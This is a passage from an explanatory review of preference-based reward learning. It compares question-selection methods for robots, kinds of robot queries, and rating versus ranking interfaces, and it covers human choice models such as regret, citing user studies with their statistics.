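The follow-up compares information gain with volume removal on a simple mathematical system, the driving simulator, a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm called Fetch that reaches past an obstacle. The robot learned the weights faster with information gain in all four environments, each tested with 100 simulated users. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes, especially on the early questions. The 2019 paper adds that information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions. Much of its advantage in ease over volume removal may therefore come from how hard volume removal's questions are.

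Letting respondents answer "about equal" helped both methods. The researchers assumed that people can't perceive differences below a certain size. With their setting, a person comparing two equally good options says "about equal" 46% of the time. If one option's reward is 3 higher, this falls to 10%. The extra answer reduced mistakes, and identical options no longer got the top score under volume removal. In three of the four environments, the robot also learned faster when it used the "about equal" answers than when it discarded them.

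The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for the real Fetch arm. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. Each then answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, in random order and without knowing which was which. After each question, they rated its ease on a seven-point scale.

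Participants found the information gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 200 times). They were also less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart, although this difference was significant only in the two simulations. At the end of each simulation, the researchers showed participants one behaviour per method, based on the weights that method had learned. Participants significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). This suggests that easier questions also produced a better objective, but the study didn't include random questions, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing questions carefully.

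### Starting from a demonstration

The follow-up also has the robot watch a demonstration before asking questions. A demonstration gives a rough idea of all the weights at once, which questions can then refine. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 questions taught the robot as much as 20 to 35 questions alone, depending on the task. In the Fetch simulation, however, the robot learned more slowly after three demonstrations than after one, because good demonstrations were hard to give and poor ones made the robot confident about the wrong weights.

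Fifteen people tried this on the real arm, comparing one demonstration and 15 questions with five demonstrations alone. They thought the robot did the task better after asking questions, and they preferred training it that way, but they didn't find it significantly easier. The robot took about 45 seconds to come up with each question, and several participants complained about the wait. One found it hard to work out what the questions were about. The robot used volume removal in this study, so some of its questions were probably confusing for the reasons already described.

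### What information gain ignores

An easy, informative question can still give the user the wrong impression of what the robot has learned. Choosing questions by information gain favours options that the robot's current estimate cannot separate. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these options tend to have a reward near zero as the estimate gets close to the truth. The robot therefore keeps showing mediocre behaviour even as it learns more about what the user wants, and the user sees no progress. The 2020 follow-up mentions later research with a similar finding about easy questions.

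Dennler and colleagues propose showing users behaviours that keep improving and look different from one another. Their method generates many candidates close to the ones the user has ranked highest, sorts them into groups of similar behaviours and shows one from the middle of each group. They tested it with people who taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make expressive gestures. Users preferred it to the alternatives, including information gain.

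Another criticism of information gain is that it treats every weight as equally worth knowing. A robot might use several questions to learn how far to stay from pets in a house that has none. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues argue that a robot only needs to learn the reward well enough to behave correctly. Their method takes pairs of weight settings from the robot's current belief about the reward and measures how similarly they score behaviour in the place where the robot will work. It then picks the question whose answer should make those scores most similar.

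The difference matters most when a robot learns in one setting and works in another. In one test, the robot learned where to hold a spoon for a patient by asking questions about one model of arm, then had to apply this to a different model. Ellis and colleagues' method beat information gain on this test, on a synthetic task, and on judging the quality of Reddit comments. Their experiments showed improvements of up to 85%. However, they simulated all the respondents and tuned them to answer correctly about 95% of the time.

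### Which kinds of question people find easy

Bıyık and colleagues made comparisons easier, but a robot can also ask other kinds of questions. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) distinguish three. In a label query, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right. In a demonstration query, it sets up a situation and asks the person to show what to do. In a feature query, it asks whether some aspect of the task matters, such as the angle of a bottle.

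To find out what people ask when they are the learners, Cakmak and Thomaz showed 12 participants videos of four simple tasks with coloured blocks and discs, and invited questions. Each participant asked roughly 41 questions. Of these, 82% were feature queries, 14% were label queries and 4% were demonstration queries. One participant showed several ways of holding a block and asked whether the grip mattered. Most questions (81%) had a yes-or-no form.

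In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink. Simon asked two scripted questions about each skill, and participants then ranked the three kinds of question.

| Kind of query | Example | Ranked easiest by | Ranked smartest by | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Simon pours cereal and asks if this is acceptable | 10 people | 3 people | 3.3 seconds |
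| Demonstration | Simon moves to a new position and asks how to add salt from there | 3 people | 2 people | 24.1 seconds |
| Feature | Simon asks whether it can pour from different heights | 5 people | 13 people | 7.2 seconds |

The ranking for smartness was statistically significant, but the ranking for ease was not (p = 0.21). The times are clearer evidence that demonstrations take more effort. Feature queries were slow partly because five people had trouble understanding them and the experimenter had to step in. Without those cases, the average was 4.1 seconds, close to the time for label queries. Simon always used the same kind of question for the same skill, so the results may also reflect differences between pouring cereal, salting a salad and pouring a drink.

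Quick answers sometimes left out important conditions. One participant said yes to a way of pouring cereal, then wrote in the questionnaire that it would work only with a full box. Another said the right answer about pouring height was neither yes nor no, because it depended. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots learn to understand answers such as "sometimes". They also recommend relying mainly on feature queries, but note that these are the hardest for a robot to generate in a form people understand.

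### Asking about what the teacher neglected

A comparison is like a label query in that the person only has to watch and judge. Recent work combines comparisons with feature queries by telling the person which feature each comparison is about. The robot picks that feature by looking for gaps in what the person has already taught it.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and carries it sometimes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it. The robot can't tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the person was too busy to attend to it. In the paper's model, when a person pays no attention to a feature, the demonstrations fit any weight for that feature equally well.

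The robot finds neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations, because people keep the features they attend to fairly constant. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the robot compares each one's variation with simulations in which that feature does or doesn't influence the behaviour. High variation could also mean that a feature is irrelevant to the task, so a language model first estimates which features a typical person would care about. The robot then names the neglected features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a study with a real robot arm, the robot learned more from these demonstrations than from ones given without guidance.

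This still asks people to repeat something they found difficult, so the same researchers switched to comparisons in a later paper. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) first uses the diagnosis to correct what the robot believes after the demonstrations. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person taught well, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that the weights of irrelevant ones are near zero. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so a robot that chooses questions by information gain automatically asks about them. Without the correction, the robot wastes its early questions on undoing false conclusions from the demonstrations.

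Before the comparisons, the robot also tells the respondent what it is unsure about, such as how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks them to focus on that.

### Simulated tests of the diagnosis

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four features that mattered and four that didn't, such as the distance to a banana. A simulated teacher gave 10 demonstrations while neglecting one or two of the relevant features. The researchers scored the learned weights by averaging the true reward of the 20 behaviours those weights ranked highest.

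Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the corrected belief scored 13.0% better than ordinary information gain after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding false conclusions about the neglected ones. When the diagnosis wrongly listed a well-taught feature as neglected, the robot discarded good information and started from a worse position.

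Explanations were less successful in these simulations. They made little difference to a robot with the corrected belief when there were two neglected features. When there was only one, they helped at first, but performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The simulated respondent followed the instruction literally and ignored every other feature, so the robot soon learned about the distance to the laptop, for example, but not how to balance this against keeping the cup upright. The method also limits the overall size of the weights, so as the weight for the laptop grew, the others had to shrink.

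### Twelve people, with and without explanations

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach the coffee task under four conditions: with the ordinary or the corrected belief, and with or without an explanation. In each condition, participants answered 10 questions with the laptop as the neglected feature and 10 with the distance to the person, for a total of 80 answers per participant. The researchers told them the task's four goals in advance.

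Explanations and the corrected belief each significantly improved the learned reward after 10 questions (p < 0.001 for each), and each made the other more effective. Used alone, they helped by about the same amount. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose easier to understand (p = 0.026). Participants rated their workload at an average of about 17 out of 100 with explanations and 25 without. The corrected belief had no effect on workload, probably because participants could not see it.

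Explanations helped these participants even when the robot used the ordinary belief. In the simulations, adding explanations to the ordinary belief eventually did worse than using that belief alone. The difference may be because the simulated respondent could easily weigh every feature at once, so an explanation could only take information away. A person trying to keep four goals in mind may answer more accurately when thinking about just one.

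The study is a limited test of the whole method because the researchers correctly identified the neglected features for the robot in every condition. The demonstrations came from a simulated teacher designed to neglect those features, not from participants. A real owner would depend on the robot to identify the neglected features itself, and a mistake would affect both its questions and its explanation.

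Merker and colleagues also compared the workload ratings with those of 12 other people, who had given new demonstrations in the earlier study. Comparisons required much less physical effort than demonstrations (3.8 against 31.7). Overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but with so few people the difference was not significant. Physical effort accounted for about two-thirds of that difference, and without it the average scores were 20.1 for comparisons and 22.7 for demonstrations.

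Participants ranked the two conditions with explanations better on average, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.231). Some liked knowing what to look for. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another had enjoyed balancing them. These two comments match the problem in the simulations, where answers about one feature taught the robot nothing about trade-offs. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could mention more features as it resolves the original ones. They have not yet tested when it should do this, or whether changing the instructions partway through would make the questions harder again.

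## Ratings, pairs and rankings compared in one experiment

What a robot learns depends both on which questions it asks and on whether its owner answers with a score, a choice between two options or a ranking. In *The Design Space of Opinion Measurement Interfaces* (2012), Nobarany, Oram and colleagues sorted such interfaces by whether they ask for absolute ratings or relative rankings, and by how much they help people recall their earlier judgements. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (written in 2022, published in October 2026), Ou, Mayer and colleagues built on this scheme and compared six formats in one experiment.

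Participants used one of the formats to steer an algorithm toward a good summary of a news article or better colours for a photo. After each answer, the algorithm proposed new versions, for at most 20 rounds. It learned what one person wanted for one article or photo, whereas RLHF trains a reward model on many people's labels.

### Six ways to answer

Ou and colleagues classify formats by how many options they show (one, two or more) and by whether people report a score, an order or a mixture of both. An order may or may not allow ties. Ou's doctoral thesis, *The Intelligence in the Loop* (2023), covers the same study and shows the screens.

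| Format | What the respondent sees and does | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Single slider | Rates one version from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree" | No |
| Pair | Marks one of two versions "This is better", or answers "They have the same quality" | Yes |
| Four sliders | Rates four versions, each on its own slider | Yes, with equal scores |
| Strict ranking | Drags four boxes into places from "1st choice" to "4th choice" | No |
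| Ranking with ties | Uses the same places, but boxes can share one | Yes |
| Labelled ranking | Drags four boxes to levels from "Excellent" to "Terrible" | Yes |

Every screen also had an "I don't know" option and an "I'm satisfied" button. The two plain rankings removed empty places, so if a respondent used only the first and fourth places, the lower box moved up to second. The labelled ranking kept empty places, so a respondent could put one photo at "Excellent" and the other three at "Poor", which shows how far apart they are as well as their order.

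For text, the goal was the shortest summary that kept the article's meaning. The algorithm adjusted four settings of a language model, including two that affected length. For photos, participants followed their own taste, and the algorithm adjusted brightness, contrast, saturation, temperature and tint. In the first four rounds, participants saw versions spread across the possible settings. From the fifth round, the algorithm chose the versions, and participants could stop when they were satisfied.

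The researchers collected data from 635 people online and kept 360 after excluding people for reasons such as inconsistent personal details or implausibly fast answers. That left 30 people for each format in each task. Each person used one format, on either three articles or three photos.

### Time, rounds and satisfaction

The single slider did worst. In both tasks, participants needed significantly more rounds with it than with pairs or four sliders. Judging one summary also took about as long as judging a pair.

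Pairs took the least time per round. The table compares them with labelled rankings, which Ou and colleagues favour. Its figures are estimates from the paper's statistical models, converted into seconds and counts.

| | Text: pairs | Text: labelled rankings | Photos: pairs | Photos: labelled rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per round | 40 | 67 | 7 | 22 |
| Seconds per version | 19 | 18 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
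| Rounds per article or photo | 7.0 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Ties | 1.8 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| "I don't know" answers | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Satisfaction out of 100 | 69 | 65 | 58 | 60 |

A round with four versions takes longer because there is more to look at, so the researchers also divided the time by the number of versions. In their results, pairs were significantly faster by this measure for photos but not for summaries, although they write that pairs were no faster.

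They also conclude that labelled rankings encourage people to express ties. Participants who gave labelled rankings did record the most ties, but each screen showed them four versions, which form six pairs, so they had six chances to record one. Ties made up about 17% of these pairs in both tasks. On the pair screens, ties made up about 25% of answers for text and 6% for photos. Labelled rankings therefore produced a higher rate of ties only for photos.

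Removing the option to mark ties led participants to choose "I don't know" more often. They chose it about once per article with strict rankings of summaries, compared with once in every six or seven articles with labelled rankings. Some were probably using it to say that two summaries were equally good.

The satisfaction results are hard to interpret because the paper's figures for the text task conflict. Ou and colleagues report averages of 73.67 for rankings with ties and 63.75 for pairs, and conclude that people were happier with rankings. But the model in their results table gives about 59 for rankings with ties and 69 for pairs, the highest of the five formats it covers. In the photo task, rankings with ties did score higher than pairs (p = 0.029). Satisfaction with labelled rankings and with pairs did not differ significantly in either task, although photo participants felt they gave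 clearer feedback with labelled rankings than with pairs (83 against 69 out of 100).

### Did any format produce better results?

The paper's main claim is that labelled rankings led to significantly higher utility than every other format in both tasks. For sliders, utility is the score the participant gave. For pairs and plain rankings, it is the algorithm's estimate of how much the participant liked what it showed. Labelled rankings have both measures, so the researchers could compare them with all the other formats.

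For photos, the results table supports the claim. On a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1, the estimated utility was 0.17 lower with pairs than with labelled rankings, and 0.06 lower with each of the two kinds of plain ranking. All three differences are significant.

The results for text do not show an advantage for labelled rankings. Their differences from the two plain rankings are tiny and not significant (p = 0.78 and p = 0.39). The coefficient for pairs is +0.229, which appears to mean that pairs did better than labelled rankings. Shorter summaries were the goal, and in the table, pairs and strict rankings produced slightly shorter ones than labelled rankings did, although the researchers credit labelled rankings with better summary lengths.

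The thesis makes even the photo result look less secure. Ou fitted a straight line to the estimated utility over the course of a session, and the lines begin and end at these values:

| Format | Text: start | Text: end | Photos: start | Photos: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Strict rankings | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Rankings with ties | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
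| Labelled rankings | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

For photos, labelled rankings start highest and finish lowest. The differences in the 2026 paper are close to the gaps at the start, before the algorithm influenced what people saw. For text, all three kinds of ranking improved over the session while pairs declined, which is better evidence for rankings in general than the paper's own comparison of averages. However, the algorithm estimated these values from relative answers. As with Bradley–Terry rewards, only the differences between them are meaningful, so a 0.6 from pairs probably doesn't mean the same as a 0.6 from rankings.

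Comparing the participants' own scores has a similar problem. Labelled rankings scored significantly higher than both slider formats for photos, but only higher than the single slider for text. The researchers counted "Terrible" as 0 and "Excellent" as 100, with the other labels in between. Someone who thinks a photo is good may choose "Good" when given labels, but set an unmarked slider below the value the researchers gave that label.

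### Testing the recommendation

Ou and colleagues advise designers to avoid single sliders when people judge many things in a row, to use pairs when speed matters, and to use labelled rankings when they can ask only a few questions. They also recommend separate buttons for "these are equal" and "I don't know".

The advice against single sliders has the most support. Four sliders needed fewer rounds than a single slider with the same algorithm, though participants also saw four times as many versions per round. The comparison with pairs is not entirely fair, because pairs used a different algorithm from the sliders. All the algorithms beat random search in the researchers' tests on artificial problems, but this doesn't show that they are equally good.

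The case for labelled rankings is weaker. Participants who used them did not need fewer rounds to be satisfied than those who used pairs. They should have needed fewer if each ranking gave the algorithm more information than a choice between two versions, as the number of possible answers suggests. Participants who used pairs were about equally happy with their results and reached them in much less time. Multiplying rounds by seconds per round gives about four and a half minutes per article with pairs and seven and a half with labelled rankings. For photos, it gives a little over one minute with pairs and more than three with labelled rankings.

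The algorithm may partly explain this. All three ranking formats used an extension of the method for pairs. It learned from the order of the versions, discarded every tie, and apparently did not use the distances that make labelled rankings different. The sessions were also short, and participants spent about half of a typical session on the four opening rounds, which left the algorithm little time to use richer answers. The researchers acknowledge that an algorithm designed for rankings might do better.

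### When scores and choices contradict each other

In an earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the two most common formats lead to the same preferences. They used 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of 13 workers rated each reply on its own from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw both replies and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences, so that a reply rated 5 beat one rated 4, and compared them with the second group's choices.

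| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: reply 1 | Comparison: reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: reply 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: reply 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs. Given how often each answer occurred, unrelated answers would have agreed on about 33%.

In the paper, ratings and comparisons disagreed about 60% of the time, but mostly because one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which happened in 45% of pairs. The two formats favoured different replies in only 14.2% of pairs. Ties were common in the ratings because about 80% of replies scored above 4, so a good reply and a slightly better one could easily get the same number.

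Some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons would have occurred even if the format hadn't changed. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement among the people making comparisons, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agree 63% of the time. The format probably still matters, because the 63% comes from combining three people's answers in each format, which should have cancelled out some individual differences. But separate groups of workers gave the ratings and the comparisons, so the study doesn't show how often one person would contradict themselves.

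The workers' explanations suggest that seeing an alternative may change which faults people notice. In one example, people comparing two replies preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People rating the replies separately marked the dense one down heavily for not following the instructions and gave the dull one an average score. In a further test, the researchers collected ratings for two replies shown together, and the preferences from these ratings contradicted the separate ratings 58% of the time.

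### The test can decide the winner

The format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because human labels were too expensive at that scale. Each reward model picked the best of 64 replies from Alpaca-7B. People then judged these replies against those of a stronger model, using both ratings and comparisons.

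When people compared replies directly, plain Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time. Selecting replies with the reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and using the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the replies separately, the gains were 5 points for the ratings-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained model, which is close to a tie. A cautious reading is that training on comparisons had a clear advantage when the test also used comparisons, and none when it used ratings.

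Developers take a risk when they collect feedback and test in the same format. A reward model may learn what people attend to when they compare replies, and that will register as an improvement in a comparison test even if a user reading a single reply would never notice it.

### Newer tests with the same people

Later studies avoided the problem of separate groups by giving the same people both formats. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types. They scored qualities such as brushwork and composition from 1 to 5 and compared paintings in pairs, with ties allowed.

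Experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities. Each expert made about 3,060 comparisons and only 250 ratings, which would normally favour comparisons, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produced more agreement when they equalised the numbers.

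Separate rankings of landscapes and figure paintings do not show whether the best landscape is better than the best figure painting, or whether either is any good. Ratings can show this, so the researchers used comparisons to order the paintings and fixed the scale with a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. With these fixed points, two ways of turning comparisons into scores gave nearly identical results, differing by an average of 0.16 on the five-point scale. Without them, the average difference rose to 0.28.

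*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of seeing two options from the effect of choosing between them. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, and said which of two was better. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats.

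| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On this measure, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Choosing the better of two translations raised agreement only slightly compared with marking errors in one translation at a time. Agreement rose more, at least for German, when translators marked errors while seeing both translations. When two translations contained the same mistake, translators working on one at a time marked it consistently in 27% of cases for English and 45% for German. Translators who saw the two side by side did so in 68% and 79% of cases. Song and colleagues suggest that an overall choice is harder than it looks because the translator has to weigh accuracy against style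 without writing anything down. Making an overall choice costs about a third less than marking errors.

AI systems that judge text show similar results. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found widespread contradictions between these judges' scores and their choices. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), scores from 1 to 5 identified the better of two replies in 63% of pairs and tied in 36%, while direct comparison was right 89% of the time. The scores hardly ever favored the worse reply, so their main weakness was that five levels were too coarse. Direct comparison is sensitive to order, however. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that being placed first gave a reply an average advantage of 8.6 points. Showing each pair in both orders balances this out.

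### Scores that drift

Someone who rates one photo per screen has to remember what a 60 meant. They might give a dull first photo 60 and then, after several better ones, give an equally dull photo 40. The algorithm is designed for a fixed standard, so it treats the lower score as an effect of the new colour settings and moves away from them. Putting four sliders on one screen reduces this problem because people can judge all four photos by the same standard, but that standard can still shift before the next screen.

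Respondents don't need a fixed standard to compare pairs or rank options, but something has to link their answers from different screens. An option that appears on both screens can do this, so the algorithms that Ou and colleagues used for pairs and rankings kept the best version so far among the options. Labels such as "Good" can also link the answers, as long as the respondent uses them consistently.

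Different people also use a scale differently. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the same outputs from eight systems, and their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. If each person had rated a different system, the most generous rater's system would have gained about 1.5 points over the strictest rater's without being any better. Subtracting each person's average would remove that advantage, but the raters would still disagree, because the correlations between their ratings were only about 0.17.

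### Preferences that go in circles

A person comparing photos might prefer A to B because it is brighter, B to C because its colours are warmer, and C to A because it has more contrast. Each answer is sensible, but together they form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these three answers would give all the photos the same reward and predict a 50% chance for every choice, even though the person had a definite preference each time.

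Ratings and rankings can't record a cycle on a single screen, because scores and places always form an order. The data will look consistent even if the person was unsure which quality mattered most. A cycle in pairwise comparisons at least shows the developer that something is wrong.

Most cycles may have a simpler cause: inconsistent answers about items that are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had AI judges compare school texts and student essays that people had already scored. The number of cycles almost exactly tracked how often the judges changed their answer when the order of the texts changed, which they did mostly when the texts were close in quality. A judge with many cycles could still produce a good overall ranking. It is less clear how far this applies to people, although *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* also found inconsistent and cyclic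 choices among qualified human evaluators, especially on harder material.

### Forced choices and the meaning of a tie

When a person finds two options equally good, a forced choice records a preference they don't have. A strict ranking of four equally good summaries implies six pairwise preferences, all arbitrary. These errors tend to cancel out over thousands of labels, but they matter more when an algorithm has only seven rounds to learn one person's taste.

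People's answers are least stable when their preference is weak. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, but 59% if they had called it slightly better. AI judges showed a similar pattern in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), often picking different winners on different runs when they scored the replies almost identically.

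A "tie" button avoids these arbitrary preferences, but people don't necessarily use it to say that two options are equal. Ties make up 30–40% of votes in the three sets of public chatbot comparisons in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025). Rating systems usually treat a tie as evidence that two chatbots are equally strong and move their scores closer together. Ignoring the ties improved predictions of later votes by 1–3%, which suggests that many ties had another cause, such as a question so easy that both chatbots answered it well.

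A slider is even more ambiguous. Ou and colleagues found no significant difference between how often participants moved a slider to the middle and how often they ticked "I don't know". A score of 50 might therefore mean that a photo is average or that the person can't judge it. The researchers suggest that an algorithm could respond to a tie by no longer exploring similar options, and to "I don't know" by either avoiding an area or exploring it more closely. Their own algorithms for pairs and rankings did neither, so the experiment can't show whether the extra buttons would have improved the results. Learning from ties did help in most of the robot experiments by Bıyık and colleagues.

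## Changing the question and training the people who answer

A tie can mislead an algorithm because people don't always mean by it what the algorithm's designers assumed. Similarly, if people choose between two clips by a different rule from the one in the algorithm's preference model, the algorithm will draw false conclusions from sensible answers.

Christiano and colleagues predicted choices from each clip's partial return, the total reward the player collects during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge by regret, which is how far the clip falls short of the best possible play from the same starting point. Unlike partial return, regret takes the future into account, so a clip that leaves the player in a bad position has high regret even if the player picked up points along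 the way.

### One pair of clips, two answers

In a simple driving game from Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a van has to reach a destination. Each move costs 1 point, a coin gives 1 and the destination gives 50. Suppose the van starts six moves away and can collect each coin only once. The best it can do is drive straight there, for a score of 50 − 6 = 44. Two clips of three moves each then compare as follows:

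| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| What the van does | Drives away from the destination and collects two coins | Drives toward the destination |
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 9 | 3 |
| Best possible final score | −1 + 50 − 9 = 40 | −3 + 50 − 3 = 44 |
| Regret | 44 − 40 = 4 | 44 − 44 = 0 |

Measured by partial return, A is ahead by 2 points, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 88% of people will choose A. Measured by regret, B is ahead by 4 points, so the formula predicts that 98% will choose B.

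*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what happens when people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return. The algorithm learns how much worse each move is than the best one available, rather than the move's reward. In the example, it would give 0 to a plain move toward the destination and −1 to a move away from it onto a coin, while the true rewards are −1 and 0 respectively. The mistake can be harmless on this map, because a van that always picks the highest-scoring move will drive straight to its destination. But the learned numbers describe good driving on this one map, not what coins and moves are worth, so the van would go the wrong way if the destination switched to the other side.

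Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real people's choices better than partial return did. This may be why the contractors who gave Ibarz and colleagues feedback on Atari games rewarded promising exploration.

The distinction matters when people judge part of a longer activity, such as a stretch of driving or a few steps of a long task. In most chatbot training, people judge a single reply, and the two rules give the same answer.

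### Fitting people to the algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by picking a rule and trying to get people to follow it, rather than looking for a rule that describes people better. Respondents first learned the point values by playing practice maps, which also had brick roads that lost them points, roadblocks, and sheep that ended the game with a loss of 50 points. The researchers therefore knew what everyone was supposed to value. The learning algorithm was not given the point values and had to infer them from people's choices.

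The researchers tried displaying the relevant figures beside each clip, training people to use a rule, and changing only the wording of the question. The table shows how often people's answers matched the rule each change was meant to encourage.

| What changed | Intended rule | People (changed group, control group) | Match in control group | Match in changed group | Learned reward, compared with control |
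|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Figures on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training in a different game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training in a different game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
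| Question only | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question only | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

To fill the last column, the researchers split the labels into training sets of various sizes and learned a reward from each. They worked out the best way to drive under that reward and scored it with the real points. A learned reward succeeded if this driving scored more than 90% of the way from random to perfect driving. The researchers compared the success rates by looking at graphs, without a statistical test, so this column is less certain than the percentages.

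In all four control groups, where nobody had told people how to choose, regret matched more of their answers than partial return did.

### Showing the figures

In the first experiment, everyone saw the question "Which shows better behavior?" One group also saw each clip's score. Another group saw the best possible score from the start, the best possible score given the moves so far, and the difference between them, labeled "opportunity cost". Nobody told either group to use these figures, but each group's answers moved strongly toward the rule that matched its figures.

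A real developer couldn't do this, because calculating the figures requires the reward that the labels are supposed to reveal. The researchers present it as a proof of concept, but the comparison is weakened because the groups judged different pairs of clips. After the first round of labelling, the researchers ran a second with pairs in which one clip ended early. These pairs are often easy to judge, since the van in that clip has either arrived or hit a sheep. They made up about 46% of the pairs in the partial-return group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the pairs rather than the figures.

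### Training people to use a rule

The training experiment fixed this by giving every group the same 500 pairs and showing each person 50 of them. People in the partial-return group learned to calculate the "score so far". Those in the regret group learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the points already collected plus the most the van could still earn. This score ranks two clips in the same order as regret does when both start in the same place. Both groups practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12, and the instructions warned each group against using the other group's rule.

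The trained groups also answered a different question from the control group. They had to say which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score", while the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of a question that names the rule.

Both groups followed their rule significantly more often than the control group did. People were also asked how often they agreed that the path with the better figure was the better path. The average rating was 4.2 out of 7 for partial return and 6.3 for regret.

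The labels from the partial-return group nevertheless produced comparatively poor rewards. The answers were the kind the algorithm was designed for, but too few of them were about the right clips. Suppose the algorithm wrongly adds 2 points to every move, so that an ordinary move earns 1 point instead of losing 1. Any two three-move clips would both gain 6 points, so the predicted choice between them would stay the same. But the best way to play would change, because a van that earns a point per move should keep driving and never arrive.

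Comparisons can expose this mistake only when one clip is shorter than the other. Of the 500 pairs, 72 included a clip that ended early, but apparently too few of those clips ended at the destination. The researchers added 50 pairs in which one van arrived early and labelled them with the true points. The partial-return algorithm then succeeded more often with every group's labels. Regret doesn't have this problem because it also depends on what the van could earn after the clip.

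The algorithm that assumed partial return learned good rewards even from the people trained to use regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it had learned how good each move was compared with the best one, as Knox and colleagues had described, but they have not tested this explanation. If it is right, labels that violate an algorithm's assumption can sometimes lead to better behaviour than labels that fit it, at least on the map where people gave the labels.

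### When training did not carry over

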